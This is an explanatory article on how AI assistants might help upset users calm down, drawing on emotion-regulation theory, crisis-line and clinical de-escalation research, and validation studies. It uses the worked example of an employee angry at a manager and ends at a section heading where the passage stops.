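# Emotional co-regulation and de-escalation as designed behaviours of AI assistants

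## What co-regulation and de-escalation mean

Co-regulation, as most carers and teachers use the word, means helping someone to calm down and cope with a strong emotion. De-escalation means trying to lower the intensity of an emotional situation before it leads to harm or a rash act. Parents, nurses, therapists, crisis counsellors and police officers practise both, with very different amounts of training. People now also bring anger, panic and grief to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the companies that build them have to decide whether an assistant should deliberately try to steady an upset user, and how.

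A user might write to an assistant, "My manager humiliated me in a meeting. He has wanted me gone since I started. I'm emailing the whole company tonight." The message contains an event, a theory about the manager's motives and a plan with a deadline. The assistant could offer to draft the email, decline to help with it, agree that the manager is a bully, ask what happened in the meeting, or suggest waiting until morning. Any of these replies may make the user angrier or calmer, and more or less likely to send the email.

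An assistant's reply depends largely on choices people made beforehand. In post-training, the later stage of training in which a language model learns how to behave as an assistant, developers reinforce some kinds of reply over others. They often follow a model specification, which is their written description of how the model should behave. A business that builds a product on the model can then add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages.

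Estimates of how many people seek emotional support from AI vary with the wording of the question and the population covered. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support, which would be roughly 25 million people. Among adults under 30, the share is one in five, according to a chart from the same survey, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a much higher share in the UK, where 33% of 2,028 survey respondents had used AI for emotional purposes within the past year. But that category also includes companionship and social interaction, and only 8% used AI this way weekly and 4% daily.

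Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had gone to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, it was almost half. The overall figure is higher than Pew's one in ten partly, though probably not entirely, because it is a share of users rather than of all adults. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) shows that 42% of US adults search for information with chatbots, so at least that many are users, and a tenth of all adults can be at most about a quarter of users. The study's wider wording may account for the rest of the difference. Gotkine (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*, gives a figure of almost one in five for adolescents.

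*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions to find out what draws people to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Posters valued having a listener that was always available, anonymous and non-judgmental, and owing it nothing afterwards. The researchers note that Reddit posters may not resemble other users. However, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults in which more respondents thought chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than thought chatbots help.

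### Where a helper can act

Emotion regulation is anything a person does to change which emotions they have, how strong they are or how they show them. Examples include exercising, drinking and ringing a friend, and by 1998 one research team had counted more than 200 strategies for moods alone. That year, the psychologist James Gross's *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation* proposed a process model that sorts strategies by when they act as an emotion develops. A person is in a situation, attends to some aspect of it and gives it a meaning, which sets off tendencies to feel, act and react physically. The person can step in at five points in this process, and so can a helper. The right-hand column below applies each point to the humiliated employee.

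| Point in the process | What changes | A reply that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Situation selection | Which situation the person enters | Suggest staying out of the work inbox tonight |
| Situation modification | Some feature of the situation | Suggest writing the email in a blank document with no addressees |
| Attentional deployment | Which aspect the person dwells on | Ask what they most need to come out of this |
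| Cognitive change | The meaning they attach to it | Ask whether anything else could explain the manager's behaviour |
| Response modulation | The feeling, arousal or behaviour already under way | Suggest a walk before deciding |

The first four act before the emotional response is under way, and the last acts after. According to the theory, as summarised in *Emotionally Intelligent People Use More High-Engagement and Less Low-Engagement Processes*, regulation takes less effort and works better the earlier it comes. Someone answering a message written hours after the meeting can still act at the early points, because Gross counts internal "situations" too. The sequence starts again every time the user replays the meeting, and the email would create a new situation by morning.

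Acting only at the last point has drawbacks. Gross cites experiments in which people who suppressed their emotions remembered less of what they had heard, and others in which suppression raised activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for exertion. A user who stops swearing because an assistant asked may be no calmer.

How much a helper can do at each point depends on what the helper controls. *More than a feeling*, a paper on simulation-based training, applies the model to instructors and learners. An instructor who sees a learner overwhelmed can make the simulated patient more stable or let the learner take a short break. An assistant in a chat window can change the situation only by persuading the user to change it, unless it also runs the user's email account. It can act more directly on attention and meaning. Asking a question moves the user's attention, and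 offering another reading of events may change how they feel (reappraisal, or reframing when a helper prompts it). These are hard to separate in practice, and asking the employee what they need from tomorrow probably does some of both. Gross offers his categories as working distinctions and concedes that "situations", "aspects" and "meanings" have all proved hard to define.

### Regulation between two people

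The 1998 model mostly describes how one person manages their own emotions. McRae and Gross (2020), in *Emotion Regulation*, define the field more widely, as attempts to influence emotions "in ourselves or others". Interpersonal emotion regulation is the part that works through contact with another person. Zaki and Williams (2013), in *Interpersonal Emotion Regulation*, classify it first by whose emotion someone is trying to change. Regulation is intrinsic when people turn to others to change their own feelings, and extrinsic when they try to change someone else's. They also classify it by whether the effect depends on how the other party responds. Response-dependent regulation needs a particular kind of reply, while response-independent regulation works whatever the reply, for instance because putting the meeting into words helps the employee sort out what they feel.

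All of this can happen in one exchange. If the employee wrote in order to feel better, that is intrinsic regulation, and an assistant's attempt to calm them is extrinsic regulation. The second distinction matters for evidence because someone who feels better after talking to an assistant may feel better because of the typing itself. A trial that compares the assistant with nothing cannot separate the effect of typing from the effect of the assistant's replies.

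*Interpersonal Emotion Regulation* (Niven and López-Pérez, 2025) restates three conditions from Zaki and Williams: someone is pursuing a goal for an emotion, they do so during a live social interaction, and the partner's presence or actions are integral to it. Company that happens to cheer someone up does not count if neither person had such a goal. In the intrinsic case, where users want to manage their own emotions, the user's goal is enough if one accepts a chat with software as a social interaction. In the extrinsic case, where the goal is to change someone else's emotion, the goal can cautiously be attributed to the developers who trained the model to answer in a calming way. An AI assistant fits the role of partner only loosely, but closely enough that research on human helpers is a sensible place to start.

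That research also divides the helper's job into stages, and the employee's message makes each one difficult. According to Niven and López-Pérez, a helper first has to decide that the person needs help and how they ought to feel. The employee has announced a plan and has not asked anyone to calm them down. Next, the helper judges whether the person can manage alone and would welcome an attempt to help, then picks an approach. People generally say they prefer listening and validation (hearing that their feeling is understandable), but approaches aimed at the cause of the emotion seem to do more to change it. Finally, the helper acts and checks whether it worked.

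A text-based assistant is weakest at watching the person it is trying to help. In *The neural correlates of regulating another person's emotions*, Hallam, Webb and colleagues (2014) had twenty volunteers in a brain scanner talk another person through sad or disgusting film clips while that person's face was visible in a corner of the screen. The face was actually a recording, and on a third of the trials it stayed upset. The researchers argue that helping someone else involves reading the context and the face, sharing some of the feeling, taking the other person's perspective and checking whether the help is working. The brain activity specific to helping was consistent with this, though the study was small and exploratory. A text-based assistant can read the user's words but can't see their face, so if the employee stops replying, it can't tell whether they have gone to bed or pressed send.

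### Two senses of co-regulation

Researchers who study close relationships use "co-regulation" more narrowly than carers do. *Coregulation of therapist and client emotion during psychotherapy* defines it as "the bidirectional emotional linkage of two people that promotes emotional stability". Each person's emotion has to depend over time on the other's, in feeling, behaviour or bodily arousal. The pair's shared level of emotion also has to swing around a steady middle, and after a shock the swings should die away. These last two conditions exclude couples who shout each other into a fury, because their linkage amplifies emotion instead of stabilising it. The evidence for the stabilising pattern is fairly good in parents and infants. For adult couples it was still inconclusive in the early 2010s, because most studies had shown only that partners' moods rise and fall together. The psychotherapy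 paper looked for the pattern in therapists and clients, using 227 audio recordings from a treatment called motivational interviewing.

An assistant does not meet this definition. Its wording and the user's mood can influence each other, so there may be some linkage in what they write. But the assistant has no heart rate for the user to slow, and nobody has shown that a conversation restores any emotional balance in the machine. A closer parallel in the human research is the calming presence of a stranger, which may settle the stressed person while leaving the stranger much the same.

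The developmental sense of co-regulation is less strict. Duke Center for Child and Family Policy's *Co-Regulation From Birth Through Young Adulthood* traces the word to descriptions of how adults support infants and extends it to young adults. A carer offers a warm and responsive relationship, arranges the surroundings so that the child can cope, and teaches skills such as naming a feeling or pausing before a reply. The brief compares self-regulation to a bucket that has to be full. The child fills as much as they can and the carer fills the rest, which is most of the bucket for a baby but may be needed only in a bad week for an older teenager. Carers also have to calm themselves first. In Harvard Health's *The power of co-regulation*, a teenager slams a laptop shut and says they will never pass the class. The parent takes a breath, says they can see the frustration, listens for the cause,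 agrees with the teenager on a way to cool off, such as getting some fresh air, and later checks whether the teenager is ready to return to the homework.

An assistant could follow most of that script with the employee. It has no temper to lose, although its replies can still become as heated as the user's. It can name the frustration, ask questions and coach, but it cannot put a hand on a shoulder and has very little control over the surroundings. A product also cannot honestly promise to care for the young person no matter what, a commitment the Duke brief treats as central to the relationship.

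Withdrawing support as the person grows more capable is harder to judge. An assistant would need to remember the user over weeks and measure their progress, and its makers would have to want people to use it less. Some prospective users see the appeal. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) gave 17 US adults aged 20 to 25 a choice of scenarios in which to design a chatbot's role. One was a plan for learning to handle emotions so as to need the chatbot less over time. Another was close to the employee's case: a heated conflict in which the user wants help steadying themselves without the chatbot taking sides. The researchers wrote the scenarios, so the study shows what people can imagine using but not how they would behave in the moment.

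For an AI assistant, then, "co-regulation" can only carry the loose sense of one party helping another to calm down and cope.

### De-escalation and its neighbours

Lowering emotional intensity counts as de-escalation only if some harm or rash act might otherwise follow. The purpose is to get the person past the moment when it would happen, which for the employee is tonight.

Soothing has no such deadline. A friend who soothes someone wants to ease their distress, and might do so by agreeing that the manager is a monster, but this wouldn't stop them from sending the email and could well make them send it sooner. In therapy, a clinician assesses a lasting problem, treats it over weeks or months and is professionally accountable for the care. De-escalation may take ten minutes and leaves the problem, here a bad relationship at work, unchanged.

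Crisis intervention overlaps more with de-escalation. It deals with immediate danger to someone's life or safety, and includes judging the risk and getting help to the person. Counsellors de-escalate as part of crisis intervention, but many people who need de-escalation are not in that kind of danger. Refusal determines only what the helper does. If the assistant only refuses to draft the email, the user can still write it and has a new reason to be angry. A mediator works with both sides towards terms that both can accept. Here the manager is absent and the assistant has only the user's account of the meeting, so it cannot mediate. For the same reason, it has no good basis for endorsement, which would mean agreeing with the user's verdict on the manager.

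Suppose a user writes that their father died in March and that they have spent the evening crying over his letters. There is nothing to de-escalate, because their sadness is in proportion to the loss and nobody is about to do anything rash. Trying to reduce the sadness could come across as wanting them to stop. Helping them cope with the evening is still co-regulation in the loose sense. If the same user wrote that they did not want to go on living, the situation would call for crisis intervention and referral to a crisis line, a professional or someone they trust.

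The employee is enraged at a third party, which calls for de-escalation more clearly than the other two cases do. The risk is that the assistant does too much. The manager may really have humiliated the employee, in which case the anger is justified and may help them make a complaint. De-escalation should address when the email is sent and who receives it, not whether the employee should be angry. If they sleep on it and send a stern, factual letter to the personnel department the next day, the de-escalation has succeeded.

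Suppose a user on a train writes that their heart is pounding, they cannot catch their breath and they are sure they are dying. If this is panic, soothing and de-escalation are nearly the same, because the fear is the problem and would cause any rash act, such as bolting from the train. But the same words could describe a heart attack or an asthma attack. An assistant working from text cannot take a pulse or listen to someone breathe, so it has to ask about the symptoms and point to emergency help before it treats the fear as a false alarm.

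## How crisis counsellors and clinicians de-escalate, and how well it works

Crisis lines are the obvious model for an AI assistant because telephone counsellors can't see the caller either, and counsellors who answer text messages have only the words. Hospital staff and police officers de-escalate face to face, where they risk injury but have more ways to intervene. Researchers have studied all three groups, but less thoroughly than one might expect given how common de-escalation is.

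### A conversation with a crisis line

The main American service is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 centres that answer calls, texts and online chats. A counsellor first builds rapport by giving a name, asking what brings the person to the line and listening without hurrying them. The counsellor then asks what happened, who else is involved and who might be supportive.

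Counsellors next assess the risk of suicide. 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires them to ask about suicide in every conversation, even one that began with a row at work. If the person has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days, the counsellor must carry out a fuller safety assessment. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version, in which counsellors weighed the person's desire to die, their intent, their capability of acting and "buffers" such as close ties to other people. If the person has already harmed themselves that day, the counsellor has to deal with their immediate safety first.

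The counsellor and caller then agree on a goal, which may be as modest as getting through the night, and a next step. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that 73% of the suicidal callers interviewed remembered making a plan to stay safe after the call, 67% a plan for any future crisis and 49% a referral to mental health services.

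These steps overlap in practice. *Telephone Crisis Intervention* describes three interrelated phases, in which the helper mostly assesses at first, then works on feelings, then turns to solutions. In *Relationship of Telephone Crisis Intervention Process to Successful Crisis Resolution*, Echterling and Hartsough found that systematic changes in the helper's behaviour during a call predicted a successful outcome, so even good advice may do little if the helper gives it in the first minute.

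### Ten domains for an agitated patient

A severely agitated patient in an emergency department may be unable to follow a conversation. In 2012 a working group of the American Association for Emergency Psychiatry published guidelines for such patients as part of Project BETA (Best practices in Evaluation and Treatment of Agitation). *Verbal De-escalation of the Agitated Patient*, by Richmond, Berlin and colleagues, replaces the traditional goal of calming the patient with helping the patient calm himself. Staff should aim to keep everyone safe, help the patient regain control, and avoid both physical restraint and coercion that would worsen the agitation. The guidelines have ten domains.

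| Domain | What the clinician does |
|---|---|
| 1. Respect personal space | Stays at least two arm's lengths away and leaves both people a way out |
| 2. Do not be provocative | Keeps hands visible, stands at an angle, avoids staring and never humiliates the patient |
| 3. Establish verbal contact | Does all the talking for the team, gives a name and role, and explains what to expect |
| 4. Be concise | Uses short sentences, allows time for an answer and repeats the message |
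| 5. Identify wants and feelings | Asks what the patient hoped for, even if nobody can provide it |
| 6. Listen closely | Paraphrases what the patient has said |
| 7. Agree or agree to disagree | Finds something to agree on and avoids negative statements |
| 8. Set clear limits | Explains the limit and what will follow, without making demands |
| 9. Offer choices and optimism | Gives the patient alternatives and some hope |
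| 10. Debrief | Reviews the event afterwards with the patient and staff |

DBSA's *10 Principles of Verbal De-escalation* (2019), a card from an American patient charity, condenses the same list for lay readers. In *Effectiveness of De-Escalation in Reducing Aggression and Coercion in Acute Psychiatric Units* (2022), Celofiga, Kores Plesnicar and colleagues tested a hospital course in Slovenia that was based partly on BETA. The course also teaches staff not to make false promises, minimise the problem, ask "why" questions or tell anyone to calm down.

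Clinicians often use the domains in a loop. They listen, respond in a way that agrees with or validates the patient's position, say what they would like the patient to do, and listen again. With the employee about to email the whole company, one turn of the loop might be to acknowledge that most people would be angry if they were embarrassed in front of colleagues, then ask the employee to leave the email until morning. Richmond and colleagues warn that the clinician may need to repeat the message a dozen times or more and that beginners give up too soon, but they think the process often takes less than five minutes. The repetition would not work well in a chat window, where a user who reads the same request for the fifth time will probably think the software is broken.

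Richmond and colleagues found few studies of verbal de-escalation, and those gave little detail about specific techniques or how well they worked. Their guidelines rest mainly on the working group's consensus.

### Do crisis lines help?

Callers generally say that crisis calls help. In a 2025 study by Gould and colleagues, 97.7% of 437 suicidal callers said the call had helped at least a little, and 88.1% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. But 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts again by the time they were interviewed, on average 13 days after the call. The study had no comparison group, and it left out callers who had required emergency services, who might have rated their calls less favourably.

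Callers' ratings of their counsellor predicted all three outcomes. Callers who felt more listened to, more involved in solving the problem and better helped to stay safe were more likely to say the call had helped a lot and less likely to report renewed suicidal thoughts. Satisfied callers may simply rate everything highly, but that would less easily explain the difference in later suicidal thoughts. Receiving a referral predicted none of the three outcomes.

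Studies that measured callers' states during the call also found improvement. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres and found that they became significantly less suicidal during the call. Only 35% took part in the follow-up within three weeks. Among them, hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling, but intent to die did not. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007) found that distress fell among 1,617 callers who were in crisis but not suicidal, and who are more like the people who bring anger or panic to an assistant.

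Silent monitoring of calls produced less favourable results. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) summarises a study by Mishara and colleagues, who monitored and analysed 1,431 American crisis calls from 2003 and 2004. Callers improved on average, but many of the measures did not change significantly. Helpers who were supportive, respectful and collaborative got better results. In half the calls, however, helpers never asked about suicidal thoughts, and in 15.6% they fell below minimum standards. In four calls the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill themselves. These figures describe the service of twenty years ago, and the network has since tightened its rules.

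Changes in suicidal urgency, meaning how close the caller seems to acting, were modest. In *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, Mishara and Daigle monitored 617 calls to two suicide prevention centres and found that urgency fell in 27%. In a later study of 1,206 calls in Quebec, it fell in 16%, rose in about 8% and stayed the same in 76%. A caller who says the call helped may well mean something other than reduced urgency, such as feeling less alone.

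Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of crisis lines and judged 80% of them to be at high risk of bias. Only two were randomised trials. The better one introduced a course called Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training across the national network in stages, so that researchers could compare trained counsellors with those still waiting. Monitors listened to 1,507 calls. The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end were 74% higher with trained counsellors, and callers also seemed less overwhelmed and more hopeful. The trial is good evidence that training improves calls, but it did not test how callers would have fared without a call.

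It is harder to establish whether a better call prevents a later suicide attempt. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed 1,656 young people in China for a year. Those whose distress and suicidal intent eased soon after the call were less likely to harm themselves later, but they may have been in less serious trouble to begin with.

AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that 35,529 Americans aged 15 to 34 died by suicide in the period after the 988 number launched in 2022, compared with the 39,901 predicted from earlier trends. Deaths were 18.2% below the forecast in the states where answered calls rose most, and 10.6% below it in states with low uptake. According to Newsday, the researchers saw no similar change in England but could not say for certain that 988 was the sole cause. The result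 is encouraging evidence for having a well-known crisis number, but it doesn't show which parts of the conversation a developer should copy.

### What successful counsellors do differently

For *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) obtained 80,885 text conversations that 408 counsellors held over a year at an American crisis service. The service asked texters afterwards whether they felt better, the same or worse, and 19.2% replied. Among the 113 counsellors with enough rated conversations, the researchers compared the 40 most successful with the 40 least successful. Both groups faced a similar mix of problems and picked from the queue in much the same way, so the more successful counsellors had not simply chosen easier cases.

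The researchers then matched conversations in which texters had described their problem in nearly identical words, and compared the counsellors' replies. In these conversations, 70.7% of texters felt better after talking to the more successful counsellors, against 51.7% for the others. The more successful counsellors used check questions in 12.6% of their replies, against 4.1%. These are phrases such as "that sounds like..." that test the counsellor's understanding without giving an opinion or advice. The more successful counsellors also asked about suicidal thoughts more often, thanked texters more often for getting in touch, and hedged more with words like "maybe". Their replies were longer, at about 16 words against 12, but still very short compared with an AI assistant's.

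The successful counsellors used these devices more but sounded less scripted, and their replies were less like those of other counsellors. They also changed their language more when a conversation was going badly. A statistical model that divided conversations into five stages, from introductions to goodbyes, showed that they got through the texter's account of the problem faster and spent more time on solving it.

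Texters who started writing more positively and more about the future and other people were more likely to feel better afterwards. They were also slightly more likely to use such words just after the counsellor had. This could mean that counsellors can prompt a change of perspective, but texters who already feel better may find it easier to write about the future. The counsellor's technique explained only part of the outcome. A model given only the counsellor's messages from the first 80% of a conversation scored 0.65 at predicting whether the texter would feel better, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

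### Hospital wards and the police

De-escalation has long been the recommended first response to aggression on psychiatric wards. For a Cochrane systematic review, *De-escalation techniques for psychosis-induced aggression or agitation*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2017) searched for randomised trials of it in people with psychosis. They found 345 citations. Only one looked suitable, and they excluded it because it was not randomised. They were unsure why researchers had neglected the subject, but suggest that funding, ethical worries, slow recruitment and the difficulty of measuring de-escalation may all have contributed. Vague definitions probably contributed too. *Is mental health staff training in de-escalation techniques effective*, a review of forensic psychiatric settings, had to construct a working definition before it could compare training courses.

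Celofiga and colleagues have since run a trial in all six of Slovenia's psychiatric hospitals. They recorded aggression and restraint on the acute wards for five months, randomly chose which hospitals would receive 16 hours of training, and did so again over the same five months of the following year. The two groups started with similar rates. Afterwards, the trained hospitals had 73% fewer aggressive incidents per treatment day than the untrained ones, 86% fewer severe incidents and about 70% fewer restraints due to aggression. Restraint for other reasons did not fall, which suggests that the training did more than make staff generally reluctant to restrain people.

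There is reason for some caution about effects this large from 16 hours of teaching. The trial included only six hospitals, so anything unusual at one of them could have shifted the result. The hospitals without trained staff also had more than twice the share of involuntary patients, although this was also true in the first year, when rates of aggression were similar. Ward staff recorded the incidents and knew whether they had been trained, which could have affected what they reported. The trial makes it likely that such training reduces aggression, but the size of the reduction is still very uncertain.

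Police training now has comparable evidence. An earlier review by the criminologist Robin Engel and colleagues found slight to moderate benefits from de-escalation training across professions, but most of the research was questionable, according to the National Policing Institute. Engel's team then evaluated a course called Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics in Louisville, Kentucky. According to CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, the city's nine patrol divisions took the course at different times in a randomised design, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Use of force fell by 28.1%, injuries to citizens by 26.3% and injuries to officers by 36%, according to NCJA, an American criminal justice association. The researchers advised police forces to combine the training with supervision and support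 from managers.

### From human helpers to an AI assistant

The case for teaching these methods to an AI assistant depends on four premises:

1. De-escalation techniques work when trained people use them.
2. They work mainly through what the helper says.
3. A language model can say the same things.
4. Talking to an assistant is similar enough to these settings for the effect to carry over.

If all four hold, an assistant trained in the techniques should help calm upset users. The evidence is good enough to justify trying this, but an assistant's circumstances differ too much from a counsellor's for us to predict how well it would work.

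The techniques probably work. Trained staff did better in the trials on the Lifeline, in Slovenia and in Louisville, though their jobs were very different. But each trial tested a whole course, so none can show whether check questions matter more than offering choices, or whether either matters at all. Laboratory experiments on venting and reappraisal are better at isolating the effects of individual techniques.

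The best evidence that de-escalation can depend mostly on words comes from text lines, where counsellors have nothing else. In Althoff and colleagues' data, most texters who answered the survey felt better afterwards, though some of the comfort may have come from knowing that a person had written the replies. Face-to-face de-escalation depends much less on words. Richmond and colleagues attribute about 90% of emotional information to body language and tone of voice, a figure that is hard to take literally, and they recommend a team of four to six people partly to show the patient that violence won't be acceptable. A calm request probably sounds different to a patient when a security officer is standing behind the speaker. In Louisville, the main result was a fall in the officers' own use of force. An assistant can't use force, and officers could use less of it without making citizens any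 calmer.

A language model can ask a check question, offer two choices or ask about suicide. It could well ask about suicide more reliably than the helpers who omitted the question in half of the monitored calls. The techniques do not seem to require a clinical degree either, since only 15% of the 132 crisis helpers in the 2016 study by Gould and colleagues were licensed professionals and 43% were volunteers. It is more doubtful whether a model can judge when to use each technique. An assistant that tells every upset user "that sounds really hard" would resemble the counsellors of the less successful texters, who gave more formulaic replies. It would also need to notice when a conversation was going badly and change its approach.

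The weakest premise is that the settings are similar. Someone who contacts a crisis line has asked for this kind of help and expects personal questions, but the employee hasn't asked for it and might resent being asked about suicide or led through a safety plan.

Human helpers also work inside an organisation. 988 Lifeline policy requires counsellors to pass training courses and centres to have a supervisor available at all hours. A supervisor must also review every request for emergency services, ideally within 72 hours. Developers train models and can review conversations afterwards, but an AI assistant normally cannot consult an experienced person during a conversation. In two of the calls that Mishara's team silently monitored, the researchers had to start an emergency rescue because the helper had not, which shows why having another person to step in matters.

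Crisis counsellors also have a duty of care. Under the Lifeline's definition of imminent risk, which Gould and colleagues quote, the danger must create "an obligation and immediate pressure" on staff to act. The counsellor who heard the caller is then responsible for doing something. A company that runs an assistant may also have legal duties, but usually nobody at the company is reading the conversation when the danger appears.

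Counsellors can also follow up with callers, whereas most AI assistants wait for the user to write again. In the 2016 study, the caller agreed to follow-up from the centre on 28.9% of the 491 imminent-risk calls, and about two-thirds of the helpers made safety-check calls within 48 hours as part of their job. In an earlier evaluation that Gould and colleagues cite, 80% of the callers interviewed said such follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves.

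Finally, a counsellor can send help. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2026) tells staff to try collaboration first and to use involuntary methods only as a last resort. In the 2016 study, helpers judged that they had reduced the risk enough to avoid a rescue on 39.1% of imminent-risk calls, but they sent emergency services without the caller's agreement on 24.6%. 988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters* puts emergency involvement of any kind at under 2% of all calls. However, Vibrant Emotional Health, which administers the network, warns in its *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) that centres record these cases differently.

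This power also puts people off. About one in five American adults worry that using 988 would bring the police or force them into hospital, according to a survey reported by CBS News. Some of them may tell an assistant what they would not tell a counsellor. But once a counsellor has sent an ambulance, the centre must try to confirm that it reached the person. An assistant can usually only give the user a number to ring, and may never learn whether they rang it.

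## Validation and how it differs from agreement

Almost every method of de-escalation has the helper acknowledge what the person feels before trying to change anything. Validation means telling someone that their feeling is understandable, which leaves open whether their account of events is right. Endorsement means agreeing with that account or with their moral verdict on someone. An assistant can tell the employee who is about to email the whole company that their anger makes sense without knowing whether the manager wants them gone. People often combine validation and endorsement in ordinary conversation, as when a friend says "of course you're angry, he's a bully."

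### Six levels of validation

Validation is prominent in therapy largely because of the psychologist Marsha Linehan, who developed dialectical behaviour therapy for people with borderline personality disorder and repeated suicidal behaviour. In this therapy, the therapist accepts the client's reactions while also pressing for change. Linehan defines validation as the therapist communicating that the client's responses "make sense and are understandable", a definition that Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) adopt in *The who and what of validation*. *The Power of Invalidating Communication*, by Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues, cites Linehan in adding that empathy is not enough to validate someone, because a helper can understand a person and still fail to let them know it.

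Linehan's 1997 chapter *Validation and Psychotherapy* set out six levels. The right-hand column below applies them to the employee.

| Level | What the therapist does | A reply to the employee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays attention | Responds to the whole message, including the plan to send an email |
| 2 | Reflects back what the person said | "You felt humiliated, and you want everyone to know." |
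| 3 | Puts unspoken feelings into words | "I wonder if you're also worried about your job." |
| 4 | Relates the response to the person's history or biology | "You've expected this since you started, so today must have hit hard." |
| 5 | Relates the response to present circumstances | "Most people would be angry if their manager mocked them in front of colleagues." |
| 6 | Treats the person as a capable equal and is genuine with them | "I think you'd regret sending this tonight." |

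The first three levels involve no claim about what happened in the meeting, although a guess at level 3 can be wrong. A level 4 reply can be true even if the employee has misread the manager, because people who expect rejection will naturally react to anything that looks like it. But a reply that stops at level 4 could imply to someone with a real grievance that the problem comes from their past.

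Level 5 is usually the most comforting and comes closest to endorsement. A therapist who says that anyone would be angry relies on some version of the facts, and an assistant has only the user's. The word "if" in the example makes the reply conditional on that version being accurate. Level 6 shows that validation doesn't require approval of everything a person does. Linehan wanted therapists to validate only the part of a response that is valid, so the assistant can accept the anger and still call the email a bad idea.

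### Three replies to the employee

The replies below begin with the same validating sentence. The words in bold make the difference.

| What the reply does | Reply |
|---|---|
| Validates only | "Feeling humiliated in front of colleagues is awful, and it makes sense that you're furious. It sounds as if **you've felt** unwanted there from the start." |
| Validates and endorses | "Feeling humiliated in front of colleagues is awful, and it makes sense that you're furious. **He has clearly been** trying to get rid of you from the start, and **what he did was disgraceful**." |
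| Validates and reframes | "Feeling humiliated in front of colleagues is awful, and it makes sense that you're furious. You may be right that he wants you gone. **Could anything else explain** how he behaved today?" |

In the first reply, "you've felt" presents the theory about the manager as the employee's view. The second reply states the theory as fact and adds a moral judgment. It also makes the email seem more reasonable, since an employee who is certain their manager is trying to remove them may feel they have little to lose. The third reply treats the theory as a possibility and invites another explanation.

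An assistant can also express agreement without saying anything about the manager. If it simply starts drafting the email, the employee may reasonably conclude that it accepts the reasons for sending it.

### Does validation calm people?

In most experiments on validation, researchers put volunteers under stress, ask how they feel and then respond in a validating or an invalidating way. In Shenk and Fruzzetti's 2011 experiment, which Kuo and colleagues summarise, the stress came from mathematical problems. Undergraduates who received invalidating feedback felt worse as the session went on, and their heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of sweating that rises with arousal) went up. Those who received validating feedback reported no significant change in how negative they felt. Their heart rate fell, and their skin conductance rose less steeply than the other group's.

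This difference could mean that validation helps or that invalidation hurts. To separate the two, Greville-Harris and colleagues added a control group. They gave ninety healthy volunteers three rounds of mental arithmetic that nobody could finish in the time allowed. In two of the groups, an experimenter spent about two minutes after each round responding to the volunteer's comments on the task. Validated volunteers heard that the experimenter had felt the same way, and invalidated volunteers heard that nobody else had found it stressful. The control group described their feelings on an online form and received no feedback. Validated volunteers did not differ significantly from the controls, while invalidated volunteers showed more arousal on several measures and engaged less with the experimenter. However, the controls had also put their feelings into words, which may help in itself. The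 experiment suggests that validation added little to the effect of doing so.

Ohio State News describes an experiment on anger, the employee's main emotion. Students thought and wrote for five minutes about a time when they had been intensely angry, then described it to a researcher who either validated or invalidated their anger. Guideposts, apparently describing the same experiment, reports that nearly all of the 307 students felt worse while reliving the incident. The validated students soon returned to their earlier mood, while the others continued to feel worse. Validation did not seem to inflame the students' anger, but unlike the employee, they were recalling past incidents and weren't about to send an email. The experiment again compared validation with invalidation, so it can't show that validation is better than quiet listening.

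Kuo and colleagues worried that validation might make angry people angrier, because angry people tend to be sure of their view and inclined to act on it. They played 126 undergraduates two recorded stories about rejection. After each story, the students read on a screen, for ten seconds, that either 90% or 10% of other people had reported the same main emotion as they had.

The validating message produced no significant overall change in mood. Mood improved after the invalidating message, perhaps because the unpleasant story had ended. Among participants who felt ashamed or sad, validation improved mood more in those who generally found it harder to manage their emotions. Among those who were afraid, this pattern was reversed. Only eight people in the validation condition were mainly angry or disgusted, too few to settle the question about anger. A percentage on a screen is a weak form of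 validation, but the experiment still gives reason to doubt that a stock sentence from a machine will calm people.

The evidence that invalidation harms people is therefore stronger than the evidence that validation helps them. Above all, an assistant should avoid telling upset users that they are overreacting, even kindly. Greville-Harris and colleagues note that patients can take well-meant reassurance as a sign that nobody has listened. The employee could take "I'm sure he didn't mean it" the same way.

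### When talking keeps the distress going

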